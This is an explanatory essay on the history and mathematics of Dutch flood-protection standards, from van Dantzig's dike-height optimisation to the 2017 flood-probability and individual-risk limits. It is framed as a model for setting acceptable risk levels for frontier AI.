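# Setting acceptable risk levels for frontier AI: what Dutch flood standards show

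## From rebuilding after floods to a legal flood probability

Dutch flood standards are legal limits on the yearly chance of a flood. They apply to the primary flood defences, which are the dikes, dams, dunes and barriers that hold back the sea, the major rivers and the large lakes. Since 1 January 2017 each stretch of these defences has had its own limit. Regional water authorities, which have elected boards and levy their own taxes, manage most of the defences. Rijkswaterstaat, the national public works agency, manages the large dams and storm surge barriers. Without defences about 60 percent of the country would regularly be under water. Nine million people live in that area and earn some 70 percent of the national product there, according to the government's explanatory memorandum on the new standards (Tweede Kamer, *Wijziging van de Waterwet en enkele andere wetten (nieuwe normering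 primaire waterkeringen)*, 2016).

In flood protection, risk means the possible consequences of an event taken together with their probability. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss per year. This is one of several measures in the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), a handbook by Dutch specialists. Others include the chance that a given person dies and the chance that many people die at once. An acceptable risk is the level that a responsible authority has decided to permit, given the cost of reducing it further. The specialists insist that how safe is safe enough is a social and political decision that no calculation can settle, since nobody can reduce the risk to zero.

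Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. The comparison with Dutch dikes is meant to show whether a society could govern the risk from frontier AI the way the Netherlands governs flood risk. AI would need a counterpart to each part of the Dutch method. Someone with authority would have to set a numerical limit on the risk, and analysts would need a way to estimate the actual risk and compare it with that limit. Developers would need technical duties that follow from the limit, and some body would have to enforce them. The Dutch acquired these parts at different times. They had the statistics decades before they had a legal standard, and it took another two decades for that standard to limit the probability of flooding itself.

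### Dikes built to the last flood

People on the northern coast were raising mounds to live on by about 500 BC, and around 1000 AD they began to build dikes on a larger scale. The mathematician David van Dantzig wrote in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956) that, until a few decades earlier, engineers had made each dike safe against the highest flood so far observed at that place. Even the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closed off the Zuiderzee inlet in 1932, followed this rule. Kruizinga and Lewis (2018) recount in *How High is High Enough?* that a committee under the physicist Hendrik Lorentz modelled how the dam would change the flow of the sea, the most advanced work of its kind, but then set the height by the storms already on record.

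The problem with the rule is that records cover a limited period. Another committee used readings from 1887 to 1917 at Hoek van Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam. It assumed that the largest wind effect in them, a rise of 2.80 metres, was the largest possible. According to Voorendt (2015), in *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy*, this gave a water level to plan for of 3.40 metres above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is roughly sea level. In 1953 the sea rose 45 centimetres above the level the committee had calculated.

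In 1939 Pieter Wemelsfelder, an engineer at Rijkswaterstaat, put the same kind of readings to a different use. He had 35,287 high tides from Hoek van Holland, measured between 1888 and 1937, and kept the half that stood above the average. For each level, in steps of ten centimetres, he worked out how many times a year the tide had exceeded it. On a logarithmic scale the results lay very close to a straight line, which van Dantzig wrote as

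p(h) = c · e^(−αh)

Here p(h) is the exceedance probability, the chance that the water rises above the height h at least once in a year. The constants c and α come from the local tide record. Each equal increase in height divides the chance by the same factor, so it shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. At Hoek van Holland, 21 extra centimetres halved it. On Wemelsfelder's figures, being 90 percent sure that a structure would hold meant designing it for 4.08 metres, when the highest level on record was 3.28 metres.

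Van Dantzig acknowledged that this was a bold use of fifty years of data. Nobody had grounds to believe that the line would hold far beyond the observations. Friction should make extremely high levels rarer than the formula implies, yet the highest floods in the record tended to lie above the line. He defended the extrapolation as the best anyone could do, since no reliable measurements existed from before 1888.

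The Storm Flood Committee, which the government appointed in 1940, concluded that flood heights have no absolute upper limit, meaning none low enough to be useful in practice. Van Dantzig remarked that a limit of 40 metres would be as good as none. Engineers therefore had to decide how often they would accept a flood higher than the dike was designed for, instead of building for the highest possible flood. The committee chose once in 300 years, which corresponded to a water level of 4.00 to 4.05 metres at Hoek van Holland.

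The committee's new levels had little effect. Engineers applied them to dikes in the province of Noord-Brabant, and by 1950 they had closed two river branches, mainly to keep out salt. The committee reported in 1942 that most dikes in the northern part of the delta were unreliable, and in 1944 it emerged that most of those in Zeeland, in the south-west, were too low. According to the historian Willem van der Ham, cited by Voorendt, Rijkswaterstaat, the water boards and the local authorities knew how bad the dikes were and failed to act, though people often blame the war for the delay. A secret Rijkswaterstaat document of 1946 listed almost 60 kilometres of dike in Zeeland that were too low, at some points by 1.30 metres. No law required anyone to raise a dike to the committee's levels.

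### The flood of 1953 and the Delta Commission

On the night of 31 January to 1 February 1953, a severe storm coincided with a spring tide and broke the dikes of the south-west Netherlands in 67 places. The flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, 307 in the United Kingdom and 22 in Belgium. In the Netherlands, it forced more than 72,000 people to leave their homes. Voorendt puts the flooded area there at about 1,650 square kilometres, and the Expertise Network for Flood Protection puts it at about 2,000. Van Dantzig counted about 9,000 buildings destroyed and 38,000 damaged, and a total loss of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. The densely populated polders near Rotterdam escaped only because a skipper steered his barge into a breach in the dike that protected them.

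At Hoek van Holland the water reached 3.85 metres, more than half a metre above the previous record, set in 1894, but still below the level the Storm Flood Committee had wanted to build for. According to the later analysis that Voorendt reports, a higher tide, a less fortunate storm track, worse timing and resonance in the sea basin could together have added another 1.15 metres in the same storm.

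On 18 February the government appointed a committee of engineers under August Maris, the Delta Commission. It advised closing four of the six sea inlets in the south-west and raising the dikes along the other two, which had to stay open for the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp. The closures would shorten the coastline by about 700 kilometres. In 1955 the Commission also specified a level of protection. It wrote that the chance of the sea exceeding 5 metres at Hoek van Holland was probably less than 1 percent per century, or 1 in 10,000 per year, and called this acceptable. For the north and the south-west, where fewer people or smaller areas were at risk, it allowed a chance two and a half times as large.

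The Commission arrived at 5 metres less methodically than its final report suggests, according to Kruizinga and Lewis, who read the minutes. Voorendt follows the report, which adds the further 1.15 metres the water could have risen to the 1953 level, making exactly 5.00 metres, and then uses tide statistics to find the probability. In the minutes, however, the figure of 5 metres already appears in April 1953, with no stated basis, two months before the Commission asked van Dantzig for statistical help. Members doubted the data and quarrelled over method, and cost weighed heavily. One of them argued that the public would never accept a standard of 7.5 metres, whatever the science, and that the works would then not go ahead at all. Van Dantzig's own cost-benefit formula pointed to a stricter standard, which the Commission declined to adopt.

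The minutes are better evidence of how the choice was made, but they do not show that the number was bad. In 2014 the Delft engineer Henk Jan Verhagen went through 150 years of storm data and put the 1-in-10,000 level at about 4.84 metres, slightly below the Commission's figure. The Commission's estimate of the water level has therefore held up rather well. Tide records could not give a reason to stop at 1 in 10,000, however, and the Commission based that decision on its judgement of what the country would pay for.

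The interim reports left out the disputes over method, so Parliament heard little about them. When the lower house debated the plans in October 1957, a Labour member considered the scientific question settled. But Henk Gortzak, a Communist, asked why the state should not spend more and remove the danger altogether. The minister, Jacob Algera, answered that nobody could remove it, that more protection would cost too much, and that the remaining danger was "a risk one should be willing to take".

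### Standards enter the law

The Delta Act took effect on 8 May 1958. It gave the government the power and the money to close the inlets, but set no standard. The minister was to determine the specifications, guided by the Commission's advice, and in practice Rijkswaterstaat used the recommended levels.

The river dikes show how easily such a practice could be relaxed. In 1956 the minister set a design standard for the Rhine dikes of 1 in 3,000 per year. By 1977 some 450 kilometres of river dike still did not meet it, and reinforcement had become unpopular because it destroyed houses and old landscapes. In the town of Brakel it required the removal of 140 houses and the historic town hall. A new committee weighed those losses against safety and proposed raising the acceptable risk to 1 in 1,250 per year, although the river had not become any safer.

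In 1988 a bill to put standards into law went to the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, but it then stalled for years. Very high rivers in 1993 and 1995 ended the delay. The dikes held in 1995, but the authorities had been unsure that they would and had evacuated at least 200,000 people. The Flood Defences Act followed on 21 December 1995. It divided the protected land into 53 dike rings, areas enclosed by defences or high ground, and gave each one an exceedance probability, from 1 in 10,000 for the coast of Holland to 1 in 1,250 along the upper rivers. It also required an inspection of the defences every five years. In 2009 the Water Act merged this law with seven others without changing the standards.

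### From the height of the water to the chance of a flood

An exceedance probability describes how often water rises above a given level. Under a standard of 1 in 1,250, a dike had to be high and strong enough to withstand the water level that occurs on average once in 1,250 years. Engineers examined the dike's strength, but the legal standard did not include the chance that it would fail at a lower water level.

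An example with invented figures shows the gap. Suppose a river dike stands well above its 1-in-1,250 water level but is built on sandy ground. When the river is high, water can flow under the dike and carry sand away until the dike collapses, a process engineers call piping. Suppose also that the river comes within a metre of the design level once in 50 years on average, and that piping then destroys the dike one time in ten. The chance of a flood from piping alone is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500 per year. This is two and a half times the figure in the standard, and such a flood can happen without the water reaching the design level. Voorendt points to real failures that had nothing to do with a dike's height, including the collapse of a peat dike at Wilnis in 2003.

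A flood can also be less likely than water exceeding the design level, because such high water does not always break a dike. The Delta Commission assumed that a flood was 12.5 times less likely than an exceedance. The government therefore warned parliament against comparing the figures in the old and new standards directly.

The new standards limit the flood probability. The Act of 2 November 2016 (*Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet*, Staatsblad, 2016) defines this as the chance that a dike segment loses its capacity to hold back water, so that the land behind it floods, causing deaths or substantial economic damage. A dike segment is a stretch of primary defence with its own standard. The definition covers failure from any cause. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection treats the flood probability as a judgment based on the available knowledge, rather than a property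 that can be measured on the dike, such as its height. A new soil survey can therefore change the probability even if the dike stays the same.

Specialists had wanted this change since the 1990s, but it first required better knowledge of how dikes fail and computer simulations of where the water would go. In 2008, a second Delta Commission backed the approach and also urged making standards ten times stricter everywhere. Later studies supported the approach but not the across-the-board tenfold increase.

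The 2016 Act took effect on 1 January 2017. It replaced the dike rings with 234 segments and gave each a legal maximum flood probability, ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000 per year. Nearly all segments also have an alert value, usually stricter than the maximum, at which the manager must inform the minister. The figures are based on a minimum level of protection for everyone, a chance of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000 per year. The government aims to reach this level by 2050, but most primary defences do not yet comply, according to the Delta Programme, the national flood protection programme. The lawyers Gilissen, Groothuijse and colleagues (2017), in *De nieuwe systematiek van veiligheidsnormering voor primaire waterkeringen*, judged the new system better than the old one, though no simpler.

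On 1 January 2024 the Water Act became part of the Environment and Planning Act, a general law on the physical environment. The standards moved from the Water Act to a government decree under the new act. The figures for each segment are the same as in 2017, as the government gazette had announced (Staatscourant, 2022).

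## How cost-benefit analysis yields an optimal flood probability

The 2017 limits on flood probability rest in part on a method that dates from 1953, the year of the flood. That October J. Th. Thijsse, director of the Hydraulic Laboratory at Delft, asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam what dike height would minimise the sum of the cost of the dikes and the expected cost of the remaining floods. Higher dikes cost more but make floods rarer. Van Dantzig, who worked at the Centre, had a provisional answer by December and published the method in 1956. His treatment of economic growth was wrong, and nobody corrected it for half a century, but the present standards still use the core of his calculation.

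### The cheapest height for a dike

Van Dantzig considered a single polder behind dikes of equal height. He defined height as the critical sea level at which a dike may break, which can be below the top of the dike. He assumed that the sea does no damage below that level and destroys everything in the polder above it. The total loss, V, includes consequences such as lost production and the cost of moving people and cattle.

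On these assumptions the chance of a flood equals the exceedance probability, which falls exponentially with height. If the present dikes have a probability p₀, raising them by X metres leaves

p = p₀ · e^(−αX)

The quantity 1/α is called the decay height. Raising the dike by this height cuts the flood probability by a factor of e, or about 2.7. At Hoek van Holland, the decay height is roughly 33 centimetres.

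In van Dantzig's model, raising the dikes by X metres costs I₀ + kX guilders, a fixed sum I₀ for starting the work plus k for every metre. The actual cost per metre rises with height because a higher dike needs a broader base, but for the dikes of Central Holland, van Dantzig found the relationship nearly linear over the relevant range of heights.

Flood losses lie in the future and may never come, so he treated them as an insurer would. The expected loss in any year is p · V. A fund that earns interest at a rate r can cover this loss for ever if it holds p · V / r. At 4 percent interest, for instance, an expected loss of 1 million guilders a year requires a fund of 25 million. Adding the fund to the cost of construction gives the total cost:

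K(X) = I₀ + kX + p₀ · V · e^(−αX) / r

The cost of construction grows steadily with X, while the fund shrinks, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Their sum is least where another centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it takes off the fund. Setting the derivative of K to zero expresses this condition:

k = α · p₀ · V · e^(−αX) / r

The best heightening is therefore X = (1/α) · ln(α · p₀ · V / (r · k)). Since p₀ · e^(−αX) is the probability that remains after the work, the same condition also gives the optimal flood probability directly:

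p* = r · k · (1/α) / V

The optimal flood probability equals the discount rate times the cost of one more metre of dike height times the decay height, divided by the damage from a flood. To use the formula for any other hazard, including frontier AI, a regulator would need a counterpart for each of these four quantities.

The optimal flood probability does not depend on the present condition of the dikes, though dikes in worse condition need more work to reach it. It also does not depend on the fixed cost I₀, but I₀ still affects whether the work is worth starting. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Economic Optimization* therefore adds a separate check that the reduction in risk exceeds the total cost of the heightening.

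The optimal dike height changes little with the inputs, because it depends on their logarithm. If the damage V doubles, the optimal probability halves, but the dike needs to be only about 23 centimetres higher. An engineer can therefore work with rough estimates. Someone who has to write the probability itself into law needs more accurate ones, because an error in V, k or r puts the probability off by the same factor.

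### The case of Central Holland

Van Dantzig applied the method to Central Holland, which contains most of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. His final figures appeared in the Delta Commission's report, in a contribution from his institute, the Mathematisch Centrum (*Rapport Delta Commissie*, 1960). The course text *Flood risk evaluation* lists the inputs as damage of 24.2 billion guilders, a cost of 40.1 million guilders per metre, a decay height of 0.33 metres and a rate of 0.015.

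That rate is lower than the market interest of the time, which van Dantzig put at 3.5 to 4.5 percent. He expected the wealth behind the dikes to keep growing, and future floods therefore to do more damage. To allow for this he subtracted the growth rate from the interest rate and discounted at the difference. The calculation then runs:

p* = 0.015 × 40,100,000 × 0.33 / 24,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008

The optimal flood probability is 8 in a million per year, or 1 in 125,000. The matching water level is 5.83 metres above NAP, which the Mathematisch Centrum rounded to about 6 metres. It described its damage estimate as rather low, so a fuller estimate would have made the optimal probability even lower.

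At the optimum, the expected loss is about 200,000 guilders a year, and covering it indefinitely would take a fund of about 13 million guilders. Raising the dikes by one more decay height would cost the same amount. The Mathematisch Centrum proved that, under these assumptions, the two amounts are always equal at the optimum. It also calculated that building 46 centimetres too high wastes as much money as 21 centimetres of dike would cost, while building 46 centimetres too low wastes as much as 53 centimetres would cost. It is therefore cheaper to err on the high side when the inputs are uncertain.

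The Delta Commission nevertheless settled on an exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000, which later became the legal standard. This is consistent with a flood probability of 1 in 125,000, because the Commission assumed that a flood is 12.5 times less likely than an exceedance. It reasoned that water slightly over the top would cause some nuisance without breaking the dike.

Accounts differ on whether the legal standard came from the formula. Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, writes that the cost-benefit analysis resulted in the standard. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls the analysis one of the arguments for it, and not the most important one. The dates favour Eijgenraam, since the 5-metre level was in the Deltacommissie's minutes half a year before Thijsse posed the economic question. That level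 was not a physical maximum either. According to the Commission's final report, *Eindverslag en interimadviezen*, a storm in the most unfavourable weather could raise the sea by more than 5 metres, not counting the tide. The factor of 12.5 therefore looks more like a way to reconcile two numbers than a step in deriving one from the other.

Without that factor, the choice is hard to justify economically. With the same costs, the formula gives 1 in 10,000 as the optimal flood probability only if a flood in Central Holland would cost about 2 billion guilders. The 1953 flood cost nearly that much in the less populous south-west. Eijgenraam reports that Van Dantzig was greatly disappointed and considered the standard far too low.

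Later research undermined the factor. *Flood risk evaluation* reports that river dikes designed for a water level with a 1 in 1,250 chance of being exceeded each year often had a failure probability of around 1 in 100 per year, chiefly because of piping and instability.

### Van Dantzig's own doubts

Van Dantzig devoted the last third of his 1956 article to the weaknesses of the method. Most of the constants were poorly known, and nobody could improve the estimates within a reasonable time. For example, he estimated that the land was sinking relative to the sea by 0.7 metres per century, but admitted that this figure was very uncertain. He expected that geologists would eventually learn more about the sinking and that longer tide records would improve the exceedance line. He was less hopeful about estimating interest and growth rates over centuries, since it was not even clear that anyone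 could compare the value of goods over such a long period.

He responded by looking for a height that would hold under the worst circumstances he considered realistic. He took the highest reasonable values for the damage, the present flood probability and the sinking of the land, and the lowest for the cost of construction, the reduced interest rate and α. Together, these values gave a dike of 6.73 metres. He thought this combination too gloomy and regarded roughly 6 metres as sufficiently safe. The 73 centimetres make a large difference to the flood probability. Using the 1956 figures, Eijgenraam calculated about 1 in 166,000 for the higher dike and about 1 in 25,000 for the lower one.

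The discount rate also troubled van Dantzig because it determines how much a flood in a hundred years counts today, and the optimal probability is proportional to the rate. He could not see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at an arbitrary moment. No market offered a rate for investments that run for centuries, but he still used an interest rate for lack of anything better.

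Van Dantzig also questioned whether expected loss was the right thing to minimise. Expected loss is the same for a certain loss of 1 million guilders as for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1 billion. An insurer can accept this because good and bad luck even out over thousands of similar policies, but the Netherlands has only one Central Holland. The damage might also jump once the flooded area passed some unknown size, because the rest of the country would no longer have the means to reclaim the land. At the extreme, the nation could cease to exist. He drew a curve with such a jump but had no numbers for it, and kept to expected loss mainly because it was simple.

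The hardest problem was how to value human lives. He did not want to price them directly, so he considered using what the state already spent to save a life, for instance by guarding railway crossings or preventing factory accidents. These amounts varied enormously. The state paid large sums to reduce dangers that attracted public attention but refused to pay small sums for others, and he saw no reason to adopt the average as a norm. As an experiment, he doubled the material damage to account for deaths. By his own figures, this would value each death in the 1953 flood at almost a million guilders, although the article gives 100,000. He thought even the lower amount was far more than anyone would accept as a general norm. Yet any amount people would accept added too little to the height of a dike to matter in practice.

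Van Dantzig also considered what he called the value of control. Given the choice between spending a million guilders on dikes and losing a million in a flood, anyone would choose the dikes, because a flood brings disorganisation, disease and shock, and may come at the worst time, such as during a war. He proposed multiplying V by a single factor to cover both lives and control, and used 2 in his illustration. He insisted that mathematics, statistics and economics could not supply this factor and that the responsible authorities had to choose it. He added that even the selection of best estimates was partly arbitrary, so part of the political decision "already hides itself behind the selection of these constants".

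The Mathematisch Centrum still saw a use for the method where a decision rests on values that nobody can calculate. Once the authorities have decided, analysts can work out what values the decision implies. They did this for the Delta Plan, which parliament had already approved, and found that it made economic sense if the works protected at least 6.5 billion guilders' worth of property and other values in the south-west. This figure lets the public judge whether its representatives meant to put that value on the region.

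### Economic growth and the falling probability

Van Dantzig asked how much to raise the dikes but hardly considered when, because the work was obviously urgent after the 1953 flood. Timing mattered half a century later, when the CPB, the government's bureau for economic analysis, had to assess a large programme of works along the Rhine. Its economist Carel Eijgenraam tried to extend Van Dantzig's formula and concluded that it was both incomplete and wrong.

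Van Dantzig's mistake was to treat economic growth in a way that made his plan inconsistent with his own formula. The plan accounted for all future growth in wealth in the first heightening, by using the reduced interest rate. Later heightenings would only make up for sinking land and rising sea, returning the exceedance probability to the same value each time. But by the second heightening there would be more wealth behind the dikes, so applying his formula again would give a higher dike than the plan allowed.

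The probability cannot stay constant, as an invented example shows. Suppose a flood would cost 10 billion guilders and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is 1 million guilders a year. With growth of 2 percent a year, the damage from a flood and the expected loss both double in about 35 years, even if the dike and the sea have not changed. To bring the expected loss back to 1 million, the probability has to fall to 1 in 20,000.

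In Eijgenraam's solution, the dike manager therefore controls the expected yearly loss, which is the flood probability multiplied by the damage. This loss increases gradually as the economy grows and the water rises. When it reaches an upper limit, the manager raises the dike enough to bring it down to a lower limit, and then it starts to increase again. In the basic model, both limits are constant. Since damage keeps growing, the flood probability must be lower after each dike raising than after the previous one.

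The rule for timing compares building now with waiting a year. Waiting saves a year's interest on the cost of the project, but it also means another year of the higher expected loss. The moment to build comes when these are equal:

upper limit − lower limit = r × cost of the project

Because each project has a large fixed cost, it is cheaper to build rarely and add a lot each time. The rule also shows a weakness in the usual test of public investments, which approves a project if its discounted benefits exceed its costs. The benefits of a dike grow with the economy, so a project can pass that test easily even when it would be built decades too early.

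Eijgenraam redid the calculation for Central Holland twice, first with van Dantzig's pessimistic inputs from 1956 and then with the actual economic growth and sea-level rise up to the early 2000s. Growth had averaged about 3.8 percent a year instead of the assumed 2 percent, and the relative water level had risen at a rate of 22 centimetres per century instead of the assumed metre.

| | Van Dantzig's rule, 1956 inputs | Eijgenraam's rule, 1956 inputs | Eijgenraam's rule, actual growth and sea level |
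|---|---|---|---|
| First heightening | 244 cm | 236 cm | 233 cm |
| Later heightenings | 75 cm every 75 years | 129 cm every 73 years | 127 cm every 75 years |
| Highest acceptable probability in 1953 | 1 in 21,500 | 1 in 4,150 | 1 in 4,200 |
| Probability just after the first heightening | 1 in 151,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 113,400 |

Correcting the error hardly changes the first heightening, so the error would have done little harm in the 1950s. It changes later heightenings much more, because they must then keep up with growing wealth as well as rising water. Van Dantzig's formula also fails when growth approaches the discount rate. With actual growth of 3.8 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, the reduced rate (the discount rate minus growth) is only 0.2 percent, and the recommended height rises sharply.

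These results also show that whether 1 in 10,000 was far too lenient depends on how it was used. Van Dantzig's 1 in 125,000 is the flood probability just after work on a dike, when it is safest. It is right to let the probability rise a long way over the following decades before building again. Eijgenraam put the middle of the range for 1953 at about 1 in 15,000, so 1 in 10,000 would have been only somewhat lenient as a signal to start planning. But the Commission used it as the level to which engineers design new works, which made it lenient by a factor of more than ten, if one treats an exceedance as a flood.

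### The national calculation behind the 2017 standards

The corrected theory gives a range of probabilities that shifts over time, whereas a law needs a number. Eijgenraam, Kind, Bak and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, proposed a value between the two limits of the range. A large project takes 15 to 25 years from the first decision to completion. If the manager starts planning when the dike passes the middle value, the work is ready at about the time the probability reaches the top of the range. They took a logarithmic average of the upper and lower limits on expected loss and divided it by the damage. With the timing rule, and leaving aside a small correction for deeper flooding behind higher dikes, the result simplifies to

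p = r × average cost per metre × decay height / damage in that year

This is van Dantzig's 1956 formula with three amendments. It uses the full discount rate, without a deduction for growth. It includes a share of the fixed cost in the cost per metre. It also assumes that damage grows from year to year, so the standard has to become stricter over time. Nobody knows how fast the water rises, but a faster rise barely changes the standard, although it makes reinforcement necessary more often.

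Between 2008 and 2011 the research institute Deltares gathered the data for the whole country. Its staff divided the primary dikes into 652 sections and estimated the cost of 20 different height increases for each, checking every metre of dike for houses and roads in the way. More than 600 simulated floods showed how deep the water would be after a breach. The government wanted standards that could last until 2050, so the analysts used the damage they expected a flood to cause in that year. Official rules prescribed a discount rate of 5.5 percent.

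The analysis put a price on human life, which van Dantzig had hesitated to do. A team at the Free University in Amsterdam asked households to choose between different levels of flood risk and cost. If someone will pay 9 euros a year to reduce the chance of dying from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the implied value is 9 euros divided by the reduction in risk, or 1 million euros per death avoided. The survey's result was much higher, at about 7 million euros according to Kind and about 6 million according to Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues. The totals in Kind's table correspond to 6.7 million. The comparable figure for road safety was 2.5 million. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues attribute the gap to people having no direct control over flood protection and seeing it as the government's job.

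The value placed on a life affects the optimal standard more in some places than in others. For the eastern part of the Nieuwe Waterweg, near Rotterdam, the analysts expected a flood to cause 3,131 deaths. At 6.7 million euros each, these deaths make up more than half of the total damage of 36 billion euros. Using the road-safety value instead would weaken the optimal standard there from 1 in 13,700 to roughly 1 in 8,700. Along the coast of South Holland, deaths make up less than a fifth of the damage, so the value placed on a life has much less influence.

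The calculation also made a small allowance for Van Dantzig's objection to averages. Households that could lose their homes would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, so Kind added a premium of 8 percent to the material damage. Kind assumed that the government would compensate three quarters of the losses. If it compensated only half, the premium would be 41 percent. No law obliges the state to pay a fixed share, so Kind asked the government to accept responsibility for compensation if it based policy on these results.

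The discount rate still had as much influence on the optimal flood probability as van Dantzig had feared. In Eijgenraam's earlier work, raising the rate from 4 to 7 percent would raise the optimal probability from 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 2,000. The prescribed rate was 4 percent when he wrote in 2006 and 5.5 percent in Kind's study. That change alone, though unrelated to dikes or water, raises the acceptable probability by almost 40 percent.

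Kind's results overturned the existing pattern, in which the coast had the strictest standards. Along the central Rhine and Meuse, where the legal standard was 1 in 1,250, the efficient standard was mostly between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and in a few places it was far stricter. Around the Wadden Sea in the north, it was about 1 in 500, compared with legal standards of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. Earlier policy had been based on the height of the land relative to the sea, but the simulations showed that river floods would be deeper than sea floods, reaching 4 to 5 metres in many polders. The comparison is not exact, because the old standards were probabilities of exceedance and Kind's are probabilities of flooding. Along the rivers, however, actual flood probabilities were higher than the figures in the old standards, which strengthens the case for reinforcement there.

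The efficient standard depends on both the damage a flood would cause and the cost of making one less likely. A flood in the Betuwe, a large area between the rivers, would cause 70.8 billion euros of damage in 2050, and one at the small town of Zutphen 6.6 billion. But making a flood ten times less likely costs 850 million euros in the Betuwe, which has very long dikes, and only 35 million at Zutphen. The efficient standard is therefore 1 in 2,700 for the Betuwe and 1 in 8,700 for Zutphen. Across all areas, Kind found that the return period, the 10,000 in "1 in 10,000", was about 38 times the ratio of damage to the cost of a tenfold improvement. The simplified formula gives a factor of ln 10 / 0.055, or 42, so a hand calculation comes close to the result of a country-wide optimisation with hundreds of variables.

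To test the results, the analysts drew 10,000 random combinations of costs and damages from the ranges they thought plausible. For an optimum of 1 in 2,000, the 80 percent interval ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Most of the uncertainty came from the estimate of damage in 2050, which combines guesses about economic growth, flood patterns, evacuation and the value of a life. The ranking of areas was much more stable than the optimal probabilities, so Kind could say with some confidence where protection was too weak, even though the plausible standards for any one place varied several-fold.

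This analysis settled the argument over whether to tighten standards tenfold, as the second Delta Commission had urged, at an estimated cost of 11.5 billion euros. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues found that stricter standards paid off in only three regions: parts of the river area, the south of Flevoland, and some areas near Rotterdam. Tightening standards there would cost 3.7 billion euros. They put the undiscounted benefits at about 10 billion euros over 33 years. Discounted at the study's rate of 5.5 percent, these benefits are worth roughly 4 billion euros, which still covers the cost, and further benefits follow after 2050.

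The state secretary for infrastructure accepted these conclusions in May 2012, and the chairman of the second Delta Commission agreed later that year. According to *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*, a later paper on the improved model, the resulting standards went into the Delta Programme for 2015, which the government adopted.

The government did not rely only on cost-benefit analysis, however. In the west of Zeeuws-Vlaanderen, on the Belgian border, the efficient standard was 1 in 200 per year, while the law prescribed 1 in 4,000. The dikes there are expensive to raise and relatively few people live behind them, so on economic grounds alone the state could have let the residents' protection decline. When the state secretary accepted the analysis, she also instructed the Delta Commissioner, who leads the national programme, to guarantee a minimum level of protection everywhere.

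## How limits on loss of life set a minimum level of protection

Cost-benefit analysis can leave a small population behind expensive dikes with little protection, as in the west of Zeeuws-Vlaanderen. The minimum level of protection makes up for this weakness. Kok (2022) points out in *Assessing economic risk, safety standards, and decision-making* that an area's expected economic loss does not show how much danger any one resident is in.

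But a limit on each person's risk does not limit the total number of deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. If the maker sells 1,000 of them, one death is expected per century. If it sells 10 million, 100 deaths are expected per year, which may cause public outrage even though each car is as safe as before. A small risk per user can add up in the same way for any product with very many users, including a frontier AI model.

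The Dutch standards therefore take account of individual risk and societal risk as well as the economic optimum. This was new in flood protection. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008) compared Dutch policies on floods and industrial accidents. At the time, the rules for chemical plants covered both kinds of risk to life, while the flood standards had no separate limit on either.

### The risk to one person

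Individual risk is the chance per year that a person who is always at a given place dies in a flood, after allowing for evacuation. It is the product of three factors:

individual risk = flood probability × mortality × (1 − evacuation fraction)

Mortality is the chance of dying for someone who is still in the area when it floods. The evacuation fraction is the average share of residents who leave before the water comes. The government decided that individual risk may not exceed 1 in 100,000 per year anywhere behind the primary defences. With that limit filled in, the formula gives the highest flood probability a dike may have:

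maximum flood probability = 0.00001 / (mortality × (1 − evacuation fraction))

According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, historical floods killed about 1 percent of the people exposed to them. In small, deep polders that fill quickly, mortality can rise to 10 percent. If nobody gets out in time, the maximum flood probability for a polder with 1 percent mortality is 0.00001 / 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 per year. With 10 percent mortality, it is 1 in 10,000 per year. If 90 percent of residents can leave beforehand, both maximums are ten times higher.

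| Type of polder | Mortality | Maximum flood probability, no evacuation | Maximum flood probability, 90 percent evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and deep | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large and deep | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Shallow | 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

The formula does not include the number of residents, so a single farm in a deep polder has the same claim to protection as a town. The result depends heavily on the evacuation fraction, for which the analysts chose cautious values that others later disputed.

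To apply the formula, the analysts simulated floods on a grid, mostly with cells of 100 by 100 metres, and estimated mortality in each cell from how deep the water is and how fast it rises and flows. According to *Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland* (Slootjes and van der Most, 2016), the technical report behind the standards, the analysts then took the median mortality of the flooded cells in each neighbourhood. This kept a few odd cells from determining the standard for a whole dike, but in a neighbourhood exactly at the limit, up to half of the flooded area can be above it. The guarantee therefore applies to each neighbourhood as a whole, not to every house. Neighbourhoods average about 1,000 hectares in the countryside and 150 in towns.

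The neighbourhood that needs the most protection sets the requirement for the whole dike segment. According to Deltares' *Veranderingen in inzichten en gegevens gerelateerd aan de normering* (2024), if several segments protect the same neighbourhood, their combined risk has to stay within the limit. One small place can therefore make a long dike very expensive. At Hansweert in Zeeland, a single polder needed a flood probability of 1 in 100,000, while 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000 was enough for most of the segment. The analysts' solution was to leave the polder out when setting the segment's standard and to give the stretch of dike in front of it a stricter requirement. Where only one or a few neighbourhoods need much more protection than the rest, Slootjes and van der Most suggest that limiting the consequences of a flood there may be an alternative to strengthening the dike.

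The analysts calculated the alert values using half the limit, 1 in 200,000. They assigned each calculated requirement to one of the classes used for the legal standards, which are roughly a factor of three apart (1 in 300, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 3,000 and so on). Two requirements that differ by a factor of two can therefore fall in the same class, which is why some segments have an alert value equal to their legal maximum.

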